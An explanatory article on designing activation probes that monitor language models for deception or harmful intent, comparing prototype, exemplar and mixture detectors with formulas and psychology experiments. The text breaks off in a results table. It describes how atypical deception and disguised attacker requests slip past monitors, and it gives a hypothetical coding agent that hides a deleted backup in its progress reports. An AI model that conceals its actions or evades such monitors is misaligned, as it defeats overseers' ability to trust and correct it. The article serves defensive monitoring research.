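# Should probes for deception or harm be prototypes or exemplar sets?

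## What is a probe, and how could it be a prototype or a set of examples?

A probe is a small detector attached to a language model. It uses the numbers that the model computes internally while processing text to score whether some concept, such as deception or harmful intent, is present. Developers use probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed the probes now running in public versions of its Gemini model. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the numbers they use. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they use about a million times less compute than having a medium-sized language model read the same conversations.

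Most probes reduce a case to its position along a single direction, which is roughly a test of whether it is more like the average deceptive case or the average honest one. A probe could instead keep its training examples and check which of them a new case resembles. Psychologists have debated the same two options since the 1970s as accounts of how people learn categories. In the prototype account, a person who knows what a bird is remembers a summary of the typical bird. In the exemplar account, the person remembers particular birds, such as sparrows, robins, an ostrich and some penguins, and compares new animals with those. The choice makes no difference for a robin, but it might for an atypical bird like a penguin, and some deception is atypical too.

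### Activations and how a probe learns from them

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the main list, the residual stream, as a shared channel. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it, some of which brings in information from other tokens. So the activations over a full stop can hold information about the whole sentence before it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) showed this by swapping activations between a true statement about a city and a false one. Swapping them over the last word and the full stop was enough to shift the model's answer about whether the statement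 was true.

A list of numbers also defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each piece of text is then a point, and a detector is a rule for dividing up the space.

To train a probe, researchers collect transcripts with labels such as "deceptive" or "honest", run them through the model, save the activations from one or more layers, and fit the probe to predict the labels. The model does not change. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, the probes use activations from six layers of the language model, from about a third of the way up to near the top. The most common design, the linear probe, learns one weight for each number in the activation. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results, and the total measures how far the activation lies along one direction.

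A conversation produces activations for many tokens, so a probe also needs a way to pool them. The simplest version that Kramár and colleagues tested averages the scores over all tokens, but a short harmful passage in a long document can have little effect on the average. Other versions take the highest score. Pooling is a separate choice from prototype versus exemplars, but it can hide an unusual case as effectively as a prototype can.

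Labels are harder to get than activations. Checkervarty (2026) notes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* that labelled conversations are scarce for the concepts people most want to monitor, so researchers usually have another language model write them. But when McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for examples of high-stakes situations, the results relied on a few telltale words, and the researchers had to filter out examples that a simple word count could classify.

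### From a score to an alarm

A probe flags a case when its score exceeds a threshold, and the system then blocks the answer, calls a human or runs a more careful check. At any threshold, the probe misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones. The share of harmless cases it flags is its false-alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms the most weight when setting their thresholds. Harmful requests about hacking look very much like the ordinary work of people who defend computer systems, and somewhat like everyday programming.

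Papers on probes usually report a different number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe ranks cases backwards. The AUROC is handy for comparing probes because it needs no threshold, but it can make them look better than they are. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On their test data, with the threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. At that false-alarm rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 10,000 false alarms daily.

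This is why a probe often works as a first filter. It classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a slower monitor that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error rate by combining a probe with a Gemini model, which received 8% of cases, than by using either alone, though their error bars are wide.

### Transfer and on-policy data

All of these numbers depend on what data the researchers test on. Transfer means performance on a kind of data that the detector was not trained on. Checkervarty measured it for three concepts by training probes on one kind of conversation and testing them on the other kinds. The AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies, and 0.80 for whether a reply followed the user's instructions. On samples from existing datasets, rather than conversations generated for the study, the figures fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59.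 So some concepts transfer much better than others, and a good score on familiar data is weak evidence of how well a concept will transfer.

On-policy data is text that the monitored model produced itself, rather than text that a person or another model wrote for it. A probe trained on scripted lies has to work on the model's own lies, which may differ in style, length and reasoning. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on synthetic reasoning and scored them on a model's real reasoning about dilemmas. Before the reasoning began, the probes' scores carried no information about what the model would decide. They became informative only as the decision emerged in the text.

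### One concealment, three detectors

Suppose a company runs a coding agent and wants a probe that catches deceptive progress reports. It has 100 honest reports and 100 deceptive ones. Of the deceptive reports, 95 are blunt lies, in which the agent writes that all the tests passed when three failed. The other five are concealments, in which every sentence is true but the agent leaves out the failed test. In a new report, the agent lists everything it did except deleting a backup. Suppose the activation for this report is close to those for the five concealments and, because every sentence is true, closer to those for the honest reports than to those for the blunt lies.

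A **prototype detector** compares an activation with the average of each class. Here the deceptive average is very close to the blunt lies, because the five concealments shift it only a twentieth of the way towards them. The new report is closer to the honest average, so the detector doesn't flag it. The detector would also miss the five concealments in its own training data.

An **exemplar detector** compares the activation with many stored examples, here all 200, and adds up the similarities for each class. If similarity falls steeply with distance, the five close neighbours outweigh the hundred honest reports further away, and the detector flags the activation as deceptive. A parameter called sensitivity sets how steep that fall is. With low sensitivity, distant examples count nearly as much as close ones, so the detector classifies the activation as honest. But with high sensitivity,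 a single honest report mislabelled "deceptive" may make the detector flag every honest report that closely resembles it.

A **mixture detector** falls between a prototype and a set of examples. It has several centres per class, or several probes. With one centre on the blunt lies and another on the concealments, it catches the new report. But a clustering algorithm may well place both centres among the 95 blunt lies and assign the five concealments to whichever is nearer, which gives the same result as the prototype.

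The new report is an atypical case, which in the following sections means a true member of a class that is far from the class average. It is also an exception, because it is closer to the average of the opposite class than to its own. The example assumes that concealments cluster in activation space. If they were scattered, the exemplar detector would have no nearby examples to compare with the report.

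### A linear probe need not be a prototype

The terms "linear probe" and "prototype" overlap but are not synonyms, and much of the argument would go wrong if we treated them as such. A prototype detector that uses plain squared distance is a linear probe whose direction runs from one class average to the other. Researchers often build probes this way. The survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing average activations with and without a concept among the simple but powerful ways of finding where a model encodes it.

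Not every linear probe is a prototype model. Many are trained with logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to separate the labelled cases as well as possible, and the resulting direction need not run between the class averages. Marks and Tegmark give a hypothetical example in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression then finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which reduces interference from the other feature. When a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression converges on the one with the widest margin, whose position depends on the cases nearest to it.

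In the coding agent example, five concealments among the honest reports barely move an average, but they can substantially change a trained linear probe. If a single direction separates both the lies and the concealments from the honest reports, training can find it, while the prototype may miss it.

The practical difference between the two kinds of probe varies. In the larger models that Marks and Tegmark studied, both classified true and false statements about equally well. But when the researchers shifted activations along each probe's direction, the mean-difference direction had the stronger effect on the model's true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight conditions. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found a large gap on one test, where a model lies about itself, for instance by passing as human. At the same layer, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.84 and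 the mean-difference probe 0.44. On their three other tests at that layer, the two probes' AUROCs were within 0.06 of each other.

### What works and what the model represents

The detector that works best may not reflect how the model itself represents deception. Barez and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only that information is present in the activations. Later layers may never use that information, or the probe may have picked up something that accompanies the concept in the training data. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene, for example by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model behaves differently. Unchanged behaviour still proves little, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

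*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case of this confusion. Researchers often train a "truth probe" on text where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In such text the true answer is always the same as the prescribed answer, the one the task calls for, so the probe could be tracking either one. When the probe is applied to a model under instructions to deceive, the two answers differ, and the AUROC can drop below 0.5. A probe that had been tracking the prescribed answer all along would produce this drop even with the truth still present in the activations, so the drop doesn't show that the model has learned to hide the truth.

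Comparing how well prototype and exemplar probes detect deception would not settle how the model stores the concept. An exemplar probe could do better even if the model encodes deception along a single direction, say because the training examples mix deception up with topic and so skew the averages. A prototype probe could do better even if the model encodes a dozen separate kinds of deception, when there are too few labels to locate them.

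### Why the odd cases matter most

The deception most worth catching may resemble the training examples least, which would make a prototype's tendency to miss unusual cases more than a minor drawback. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Researchers have simpler stand-ins, such as a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice, but this behavior looks more like a reflex than a plan.

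Role-play is another common stand-in. One benchmark prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the scene like fiction and even described its own rigid posture. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. A probe trained on such transcripts may learn what role-played lying looks like. Smith and colleagues also expect, by default, that each of the simpler kinds of deception has its own internal mechanism, in which case there may be no common signal for a probe to find. They argue that nobody can currently check whether a detector built on simple cases works on strategic ones, not that it must fail.

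Someone who wants help with an attack also has good reason to disguise the request by phrasing it as a defender would, which moves it towards the average of the harmless examples. Kramár and colleagues concede that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Storing examples helps a probe detect a disguised request if the set already contains a similar one. If Smith and colleagues are right, no one has yet confirmed an example of strategic deception that could be stored.

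## What does each design compute, and when do they agree?

Every detector in this section takes an activation $x$ and returns a score. How much a single stored example can change the verdict depends on the formula that turns distances into that score. The formulas come from statistics, machine learning and psychology, and several are the same formula with different settings.

### From two averages to one direction

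Let $\mu_+$ be the average activation of the deceptive training examples and $\mu_-$ the average of the honest ones. A prototype detector measures the squared distance from $x$ to each average and subtracts one from the other:

$$s(x) = \|x-\mu_-\|^2 - \|x-\mu_+\|^2$$

The score is positive when $x$ is closer to the deceptive average. To see why this is a linear probe, multiply out a squared distance:

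$$\|x-\mu\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\mu^\top x + \|\mu\|^2$$

Here $\mu^\top x$ means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The term $\|x\|^2$ appears in both distances, so it cancels:

$$s(x) = 2(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top x + \|\mu_-\|^2 - \|\mu_+\|^2$$

The weights are twice the difference between the averages, and the remaining term is a constant. The score is zero on a flat boundary halfway between the averages, perpendicular to the line joining them. Marks and Tegmark use the direction $\mu_+-\mu_-$ in their mass-mean probe.

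A prototype probe keeps only the two class averages from its training data. Two training sets with the same averages therefore produce the same probe, even if the deceptive examples form one tight cluster in the first set and two distant clusters in the second.

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) gives the same derivation for neural networks that learn new classes from a handful of examples. Squared distance worked well there even though it makes the final step linear, and the paper hypothesizes that the network feeding that step can learn all the nonlinearity required. But the researchers trained that network to place members of a class near their average. A probe uses existing activations from a language model that was not trained to group its deceptive outputs around one point.

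### Correcting for spread

Some of the numbers in an activation vary a lot for reasons unrelated to deception. Linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936, gives those numbers less weight:

$$s_{\text{LDA}}(x) = (\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + \text{constant}$$

Linear discriminant analysis assumes that the two classes share a covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, which describes how much each number varies around its class average and how pairs of numbers vary together. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 on each of two unrelated numbers, which have variances of 10 and 1. The mean-difference probe weights them equally, whereas linear discriminant analysis gives the noisier number a tenth as much weight as the other.

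This is still a prototype detector, because it compares distances to two averages after rescaling the space so that the examples spread equally in every direction. Marks and Tegmark apply the rescaling when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Other kinds of data may spread differently, and the rescaling could then tilt the probe the wrong way.

With 200 reports and several thousand numbers per activation, the examples do not vary at all in most directions, so $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every variance. As the constant grows, the direction approaches the plain mean difference.

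### Logistic regression learns from its errors

Logistic regression starts from a probability instead of from averages:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}}$$

Training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make the training labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$ on large weights. At the best solution, the weights satisfy

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i (t_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

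where $t_i$ is 1 for a deceptive example and 0 for an honest one, and $p_i$ is the probability that the trained probe assigns to that example. So each example counts in proportion to the probe's error on it. A blunt lie that the probe scores at 0.99 enters the sum with a weight of 0.01. A concealment that it scores at 0.3 enters with a weight of 0.7, which is seventy times as much. The direction therefore depends mainly on cases near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and this is why logistic regression is better described as a boundary model than as a prototype.

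The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, determines how far this goes. When $\lambda$ is very large, the weights shrink until the probe assigns nearly the same probability to everything. All the examples in a class then count equally, and $w$ points along $\mu_+-\mu_-$, as in the mean-difference probe. When $\lambda$ is close to zero and a flat boundary can separate the classes, the probe approaches the widest-margin boundary. If each activation has more numbers than there are training examples, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the training set, even with random labels. Two research groups that both use "logistic regression probes" can therefore be testing quite different detectors if their penalties differ.

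The boundary is flat whatever the penalty. If one kind of deception lies on one side of the honest cases and another kind lies on the opposite side, no choice of $w$ and $b$ will flag both kinds without also flagging honest cases.

### The generalized context model

The standard exemplar formula comes from the psychologist Robert Nosofsky, who published the generalized context model in 1986 as an extension of an earlier model by Medin and Schaffer. It first computes the distance between the new case $x$ and each stored example $x_i$:

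$$d(x,x_i) = \Big(\sum_k a_k\,|x_k - x_{ik}|^r\Big)^{1/r}$$

With $r=2$ and equal weights, this is ordinary straight-line distance, up to a constant factor. With $r=1$, it adds up the differences on each dimension. The $a_k$ are attention weights, which *Representational Shifts During Category Learning* (Vanpaemel and Navarro, 2007) describes as the proportion of attention that a person gives to each dimension. Psychologists usually work with a few dimensions, such as size and angle, and can estimate a weight for each. An activation detector would need thousands of weights, so its designer would probably set them equal or take them from the variances, as linear discriminant analysis does.

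The model then converts distance into similarity:

$$\eta(x,x_i) = e^{-c\,d(x,x_i)^q}$$

The parameter $c$ is the sensitivity. With $q=1$, similarity falls exponentially with distance, a pattern Roger Shepard found in many experiments on how people and animals extend a learned response to new stimuli. At $c=1$, an example at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.37, one at distance 2 has 0.14, and one at distance 5 has 0.007. With $q=2$, similarity follows a Gaussian bell curve, which is flatter near the example and falls faster further out.

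Finally, the model adds up the similarities within each class and compares the totals:

$$S_+(x) = \sum_{i \in +}\eta(x,x_i), \qquad P(+\mid x) = \frac{b_+S_+(x)}{b_+S_+(x)+b_-S_-(x)}$$

The biases $b_+$ and $b_-$ allow for a general tendency to prefer one answer. In an experiment, $P$ is the predicted rate at which people choose a category, right or wrong. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, point out that engineers fit a classifier to the correct labels, whereas psychologists fit a model to people's responses. In a detector, $P$ is a score that increases with the ratio $S_+/S_-$, so changing the biases is equivalent to moving the threshold and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

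### Neighbours and kernels

Machine learning has close relatives of this model. The $k$-nearest-neighbour classifier replaces the gradual fall in similarity with a cut-off, so that the $k$ closest examples get one vote each and the others get none. Kernel classifiers keep a gradual similarity function, which they call a kernel, but learn a separate weight for each stored example:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\eta(x,x_i) + b$$

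Fitting these weights by logistic regression gives kernel logistic regression. ALCOVE, a neural-network version of Nosofsky's model that John Kruschke published in 1992, has essentially this form.

Ordinary logistic regression resembles these methods because its weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples. Its score is therefore also a weighted sum over examples, with the dot product $x_i^\top x$ in place of similarity. The dot product doesn't fade with distance, so the boundary cannot curve around a cluster.

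Learned weights make a kernel classifier more flexible but also more prone to fitting noise. Suppose two stored reports have a similarity of 0.98 to each other and opposite labels, perhaps because someone mislabelled one. To output exactly $+1$ on the first and $-1$ on the second, the classifier needs weights of 50 and $-50$. The score of a new report near them would then depend on tiny differences in its distances to the two. A penalty on large weights prevents this by allowing the classifier to get one of the pair wrong. The generalized context model in its basic form avoids the problem because every example has a weight of one, but it can't give a mislabelled example less weight.

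### Turning the sensitivity down, and up

An exemplar detector can store every training example and still behave like a prototype. Take Gaussian similarity with ordinary distance. When $c$ times the squared distance is small, $e^{-c\,d^2}$ is approximately $1-c\,d^2$, so the average similarity of $x$ to the deceptive examples is about 1 minus $c$ times the average squared distance to them. That average splits into two parts:

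$$\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\in +}\|x-x_i\|^2 = \|x-\mu_+\|^2 + V_+$$

The variance $V_+$ is the average squared distance of the deceptive examples from their own average, and it does not depend on $x$. Subtracting the average similarity to the honest examples from the average similarity to the deceptive ones gives

$$c\,\big[\,\|x-\mu_-\|^2 - \|x-\mu_+\|^2 + V_- - V_+\,\big] = c\,\big[\,s(x) + V_- - V_+\,\big]$$

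This is the mean-difference probe with a shifted threshold. The shift favours the less varied class, so if deceptive reports vary more than honest ones, the detector flags fewer cases than the prototype does. Both rank cases in the same order, so their AUROC is the same.

Whether a given $c$ counts as low sensitivity depends on the scale of the activations. When $c\,d^2$ is 0.1, the true similarity is 0.905 and the approximation gives 0.9. When it is 1, the true similarity is 0.37 and the approximation gives 0. If typical squared distances are around 10,000, even $c=0.001$ is high, because $c\,d^2$ is around 10. A researcher who sets $c$ too low may unintentionally test a prototype and find that storing examples brings no improvement. The equivalence is exact only for Gaussian similarity. With $q=1$, a low-sensitivity detector compares average distances instead of average squared distances,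 and its boundary can bend a little.

High sensitivity has the opposite effect. Suppose the nearest deceptive example is at a squared distance of 4 from $x$ and the nearest honest one is at 5. With $c=0.1$, the deceptive example counts 1.1 times as much as the honest one. With $c=10$, it counts about 22,000 times as much. As $c$ grows, the influence of every example except the closest becomes negligible, and the detector becomes a single-nearest-neighbour classifier. If $k$ in a nearest-neighbour classifier is raised to the number of stored examples, they all vote on every case and the larger class always wins, so raising $k$ does not reproduce the prototype.

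The usual way to choose $c$ is cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out labelled data. This method has a weakness when the detector is meant to catch unusual cases. If 95 of 100 deceptive examples are blunt lies, they largely determine which value is chosen, and that value may be too low for the other five to have any effect.

### Between one centre and one per example

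Sensitivity is one way to move between the two designs. The other is to change how many points represent each class. Vanpaemel and Navarro use a framework called the varying abstraction model, which divides the members of a category into clusters, replaces each cluster with its average $m_j$, and weights it by its share of the members:

$$S(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{q}\frac{n_j}{n}\,e^{-c\,d(x,m_j)}$$

Here $q$ is the number of clusters, $n_j$ is the number of members in cluster $j$, and $n$ is the size of the category. The model reduces to the prototype model when $q = 1$ and to the exemplar model when $q = n$.

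They illustrate it with a category whose five members lie on a line at −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.3 and 0.4, with a sensitivity of 10. The overall average is 0.08, in the gap between the group of three and the group of two. Putting these values into the formula gives the following similarities at two places, one in the gap and one in the middle of the smaller group:

| Representation | Stored points | Similarity at 0.08 | Similarity at 0.35 |
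|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Two clusters | −0.1 and 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Exemplars | all five members | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The prototype gives its highest possible value at a point where the category has no members, and a very low value between two members. Two clusters do better than five exemplars at 0.35 because the smaller group's centre is exactly there, and both of its members contribute to it.

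Finding the clusters is the hard part. Four items can be divided into clusters in 15 ways and seven items in 877, so two categories of seven items have 769,129 combinations. Vanpaemel and Navarro tried only 49 of them, chosen by a clustering algorithm. A hundred deceptive reports can be grouped in far too many ways to search exhaustively, so the designer has to rely on some rule for forming clusters. Psychologists have proposed several rules, which differ in how they treat rare cases.

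In Yves Rosseel's mixture model of 2002, the modeller fixes the number of clusters in advance. John Anderson's rational model (1990) adds clusters as the data arrive. In the notation of Griffiths, Canini and colleagues (2007), in *Unifying Rational Models of Categorization via the Hierarchical Dirichlet Process*, the next item joins an existing cluster $k$ or starts a new one with prior probabilities

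$$P(\text{cluster } k) = \frac{M_k}{N+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new cluster}) = \frac{\alpha}{N+\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of items so far, $M_k$ is the number already in cluster $k$, and $\alpha$ sets how readily new clusters form. After 100 reports with $\alpha=1$, the prior probability of a new cluster is 1 in 101. The model multiplies these priors by how well the item fits each cluster, so a report that is unlike all the others can still start its own. Anderson's model also treats the category label as just another feature of the item, which means that one cluster can contain both deceptive and honest reports.

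*SUSTAIN*, a model by Love, Medin and Gureckis (2004), creates a new cluster when it puts an item in the wrong category. This looks like the most promising of the rules for detectors. In the coding agent example, a clustering algorithm could leave the concealments without a centre, but this rule would add one at the first concealment that the existing centres misclassify. However, it would also add one for a mislabelled honest report.

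A similar choice comes up when a designer keeps only some of the examples. Zubek and Kuncheva describe two classic procedures. Hart's condensing procedure (1968) adds an example to the store only if the examples already there misclassify it, so it tends to keep exceptions and cases near the boundary. Wilson's editing procedure (1972) deletes every example that its $k$ nearest neighbours would misclassify. This removes noise, but it can also remove the cases that a detector most needs. If five concealments form a tight group among honest reports, editing with $k=3$ keeps them all, because each has four similar neighbours. With $k=11$, seven honest reports outnumber those four, so editing deletes all five concealments.

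Griffiths and colleagues bring most of these models into one family. In their version, each category has its own number of clusters, which the data help to determine. When $\alpha$ approaches zero, every category has a single cluster and the model is a prototype model. When $\alpha$ grows without limit and the categories share no clusters, every item has its own cluster and the model is an exemplar model. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* had already proved part of this link by showing that Anderson's model reduces to Medin and Schaffer's in special cases where each cluster holds one example. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (2019) presents a similar idea in machine learning, representing each class by a set of clusters and inferring their number from the data.

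A detector may not need the extra machinery. In *Abstraction and Generalization*, Kuncheva compared four of these adaptive models with plain prototype and exemplar models on three artificial and three natural category structures. The varying abstraction model did well, but so did an ordinary exemplar model with an adapted sensitivity parameter. The low-sensitivity limit suggests why, since lowering sensitivity alone can make a model that keeps every example behave much like a prototype model. But adjusting sensitivity alone can't make it act as a prototype in one part of the space and as a nearest-neighbour rule in another.

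### Each score as an estimate of density

In *Categorization as probability density estimation* (1995), Ashby and Alfonso-Reese gave the two designs a common interpretation. Suppose we knew the density of each class, meaning how often deceptive and honest reports produce activations near any given point. Bayes' rule would then give the probability that a report is deceptive:

$$P(+\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid +)\,P(+)}{p(x\mid +)\,P(+) + p(x\mid -)\,P(-)}$$

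This has the same form as the choice rule in the generalized context model. The average similarity to a class corresponds to the density, and the class's share of the stored examples corresponds to the base rate $P(+)$. Adding similarities instead of averaging them weights each class by that share, so storing 100 deceptive and 100 honest reports sets the base rate of deception to one half. The true rate in deployment might be one in ten thousand, and the designer has to correct for the difference through the biases or the threshold.

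The designs differ in how they estimate the density. A prototype detector is parametric: it assumes a shape and fits only a few numbers. With plain squared distance, the shape is a round Gaussian cloud of the same size for each class. Linear discriminant analysis allows the clouds to be stretched, as long as both have the same stretch. An exemplar detector is nonparametric. It places a small bump on every example and adds the bumps up, which is called kernel density estimation. Mixtures fall between the two, so Rosseel (1996), in *Connectionist Models of Categorization*, called a model built from several Gaussians per category "semi-parametric". Logistic regression estimates only the probability of the label, without estimating the densities.

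The designs agree when both classes are round clouds of equal size. The best boundary is then the flat one halfway between their averages, and every method here will approach it given enough data and a sensible sensitivity. If the clouds are stretched in the same way, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression still approach the best boundary, but the mean-difference probe may not. The designs also agree when there is only one example per class, because that example is its own average. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes this in comparing prototypical networks with matching networks, which compare a new case with each stored example. The designs differ when a class has several clusters, or a few members far from the rest.

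A kernel density estimate, which is nonparametric, is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true density, whatever its shape, as examples accumulate and the bumps narrow at a suitable rate. A prototype that assumes the wrong shape stays wrong no matter how many examples it is given. This makes the exemplar design look safer, and Ashby and Alfonso-Reese showed that in most applications exemplar models predict nearly optimal performance.

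Those applications had few dimensions, but activations have thousands. For a smooth density in one dimension, halving the mean squared error of a kernel estimate takes about 2.4 times as many examples. In 100 dimensions, it takes about 67 million times as many, and no set of labelled deception could be that large. An exemplar detector on activations can only work well if the relevant differences lie in far fewer dimensions than the activation has, or if it can get the boundary right without getting the density right. Both are possible, the second because classification only requires knowing which density is higher. But consistency as the number of examples grows is a weak argument for storing 200 of them.

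### Far from all the data

A monitor will eventually be applied to an activation unlike any in its training set, such as one from a conversation in an unfamiliar language or format. A linear probe's score changes at a constant rate along the probe's direction, so an activation far enough along it gets a near-certain score even if no training example is nearby. Moving an activation at right angles to that direction leaves its score unchanged, however far it ends up from the training data, so the score doesn't show that the activation is unusual.

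Similarity to stored examples instead fades to zero with distance, but whether the detector becomes less confident depends on how it combines the similarities. Kernel logistic regression adds and subtracts them, so its score returns to the constant $b$, and with $b=0$ the probability returns to one half. The generalized context model divides them, and the ratio can be large even when both numbers are tiny. With Gaussian similarity, the closest example of each class dominates at long range, and the logarithm of the ratio is roughly $c$ times the difference between the two squared distances. The $\|x\|^2$ terms cancel, as in the first derivation, so the log ratio again grows linearly. With exponential similarity, the log ratio depends on the difference between the plain distances. That difference can't exceed the distance between the two examples, so the confidence levels off, possibly at a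 high value.

An exemplar detector can avoid false confidence by checking the total $S_+ + S_-$ as well as the ratio. A low total means nothing in the store resembles the new case, and the system could pass it to a slower monitor whatever the ratio. A prototype detector can do something similar if it keeps the distance to the nearer average, which it loses when $\|x\|^2$ cancels.

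## What did experiments on people find?

Psychologists tested these formulas by teaching people invented categories of dot patterns, cartoon faces or nonsense words. In a typical experiment, a person sorts items into category A or B and learns after each guess whether it was right. Later the person sorts a mixture of old and new items without feedback. The experimenters know every example the person has seen, so they can use each formula to predict which items people will get wrong.

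The formula that best predicts people's mistakes doesn't necessarily make the fewest mistakes itself. The experiments are still relevant to choosing a detector, because psychologists built many of them around items whose classification depends on whether they are compared with averages or with stored examples.

### The pattern that nobody had seen

In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele published experiments with patterns of dots. Each category had an original pattern, and its members were copies with the dots moved a little in random directions. People learned to sort the copies without seeing the originals. In a later test, they sorted the originals nearly as well as the copies from training, and better than new copies. In a 1970 study that delayed the test by several days, people's accuracy fell more on the training copies than on the originals.

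Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, describe the usual explanation at the time, which was that people average the examples of a category into a prototype and also remember some individual examples, but forget those sooner than the prototype.

*A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) revisits a similar result from a 1977 experiment, in which Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth had people sort cards describing members of two fictional clubs. People were most accurate on the typical member of each club, even if no card had shown that member. They were better at recognising cards they had seen ten times than cards they had seen once, but no better at classifying them. This is hard to explain with a model that stores every presentation separately, because a card seen ten times would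 then count ten times.

The success with unseen originals is much less of a problem for exemplar models than it looks. An original lies in the middle of its copies, so it resembles all of them fairly closely. Suppose four training copies each lie at distance 1 from the original, in four unrelated directions, which puts them 1.41 from one another. A new copy lies at distance 1 in a fifth direction. With exponential similarity, the sums over the four stored copies are as follows:

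| Test pattern | Sensitivity 1 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A training copy | 1.73 | 2.48 |
| The original, never seen | 1.47 | 2.43 |
| A new copy | 0.97 | 1.97 |

At a sensitivity of 1, the model produces the same order that Posner and Keele found, although it has stored no prototype. The second column imitates forgetting. Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as stored examples coming to seem more alike, which is the same as lowering the sensitivity. In that column, the training copy loses nearly all of its lead over the original.

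Douglas Hintzman took this idea further in 1986, proposing that every experience leaves its own memory trace and that people don't compute an average in advance. A new pattern activates all the traces at once, the similar ones most strongly, and the person responds to the combined result. So good performance on an unseen prototype can't show that people store prototypes. To test between the two accounts, psychologists needed items on which they make opposite predictions.

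### Nine items that set the accounts against each other

Medin and Schaffer found such items. Their stimuli had four features with two values each. In one experiment the features were the colour, shape, size and number of geometric forms, so 1010 might stand for two small red triangles. Psychologists call the design the 5-4 categories because category A had five members and category B had four.

The key comparison is between 1110 and 1010, both in category A. The most common value in A is 1 on every feature, so its typical member is 1111. The two items differ only on the second feature, where 1110 has the typical value. Any model that adds up evidence feature by feature should therefore predict that 1110 is easier or, if it ignores the second feature, that the two are equally easy.

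Counting neighbours, the items that differ by only one feature, gives the opposite answer. The item 1010 has two neighbours among the other members of A and none in B, while 1110 has only one in A and two in B.

Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model, the forerunner of the generalized context model, multiplies the similarity of two items by a fraction for each feature on which they differ. If the fraction is 0.3, the item 1110 has a summed similarity of 1.57 to category A (1 for itself, 0.3 for the one item that differs from it on one feature, and 0.09 for each of the three that differ on two) and 0.64 to category B. The probability of classifying it correctly is therefore 1.57 divided by 2.21, or 0.71. For 1010, the sums are 1.65 and 0.30, and the probability is 0.85.

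The table below shows this probability for all nine items, next to the mean-difference score from the previous section. A positive score means the item falls on the correct side. The last two columns give the average number of errors people made on each item during training, for geometric shapes and schematic faces respectively.

| Item | Category | Prototype score | Exemplar probability | Errors, shapes | Errors, faces |
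|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 0.84 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 1010 | A | 0.64 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 1011 | A | 1.34 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 1101 | A | 0.44 | 0.74 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 0111 | A | 0.44 | 0.74 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 1100 | B | 0.26 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| 0110 | B | 0.26 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 12.9 |
| 0001 | B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 0000 | B | 1.56 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

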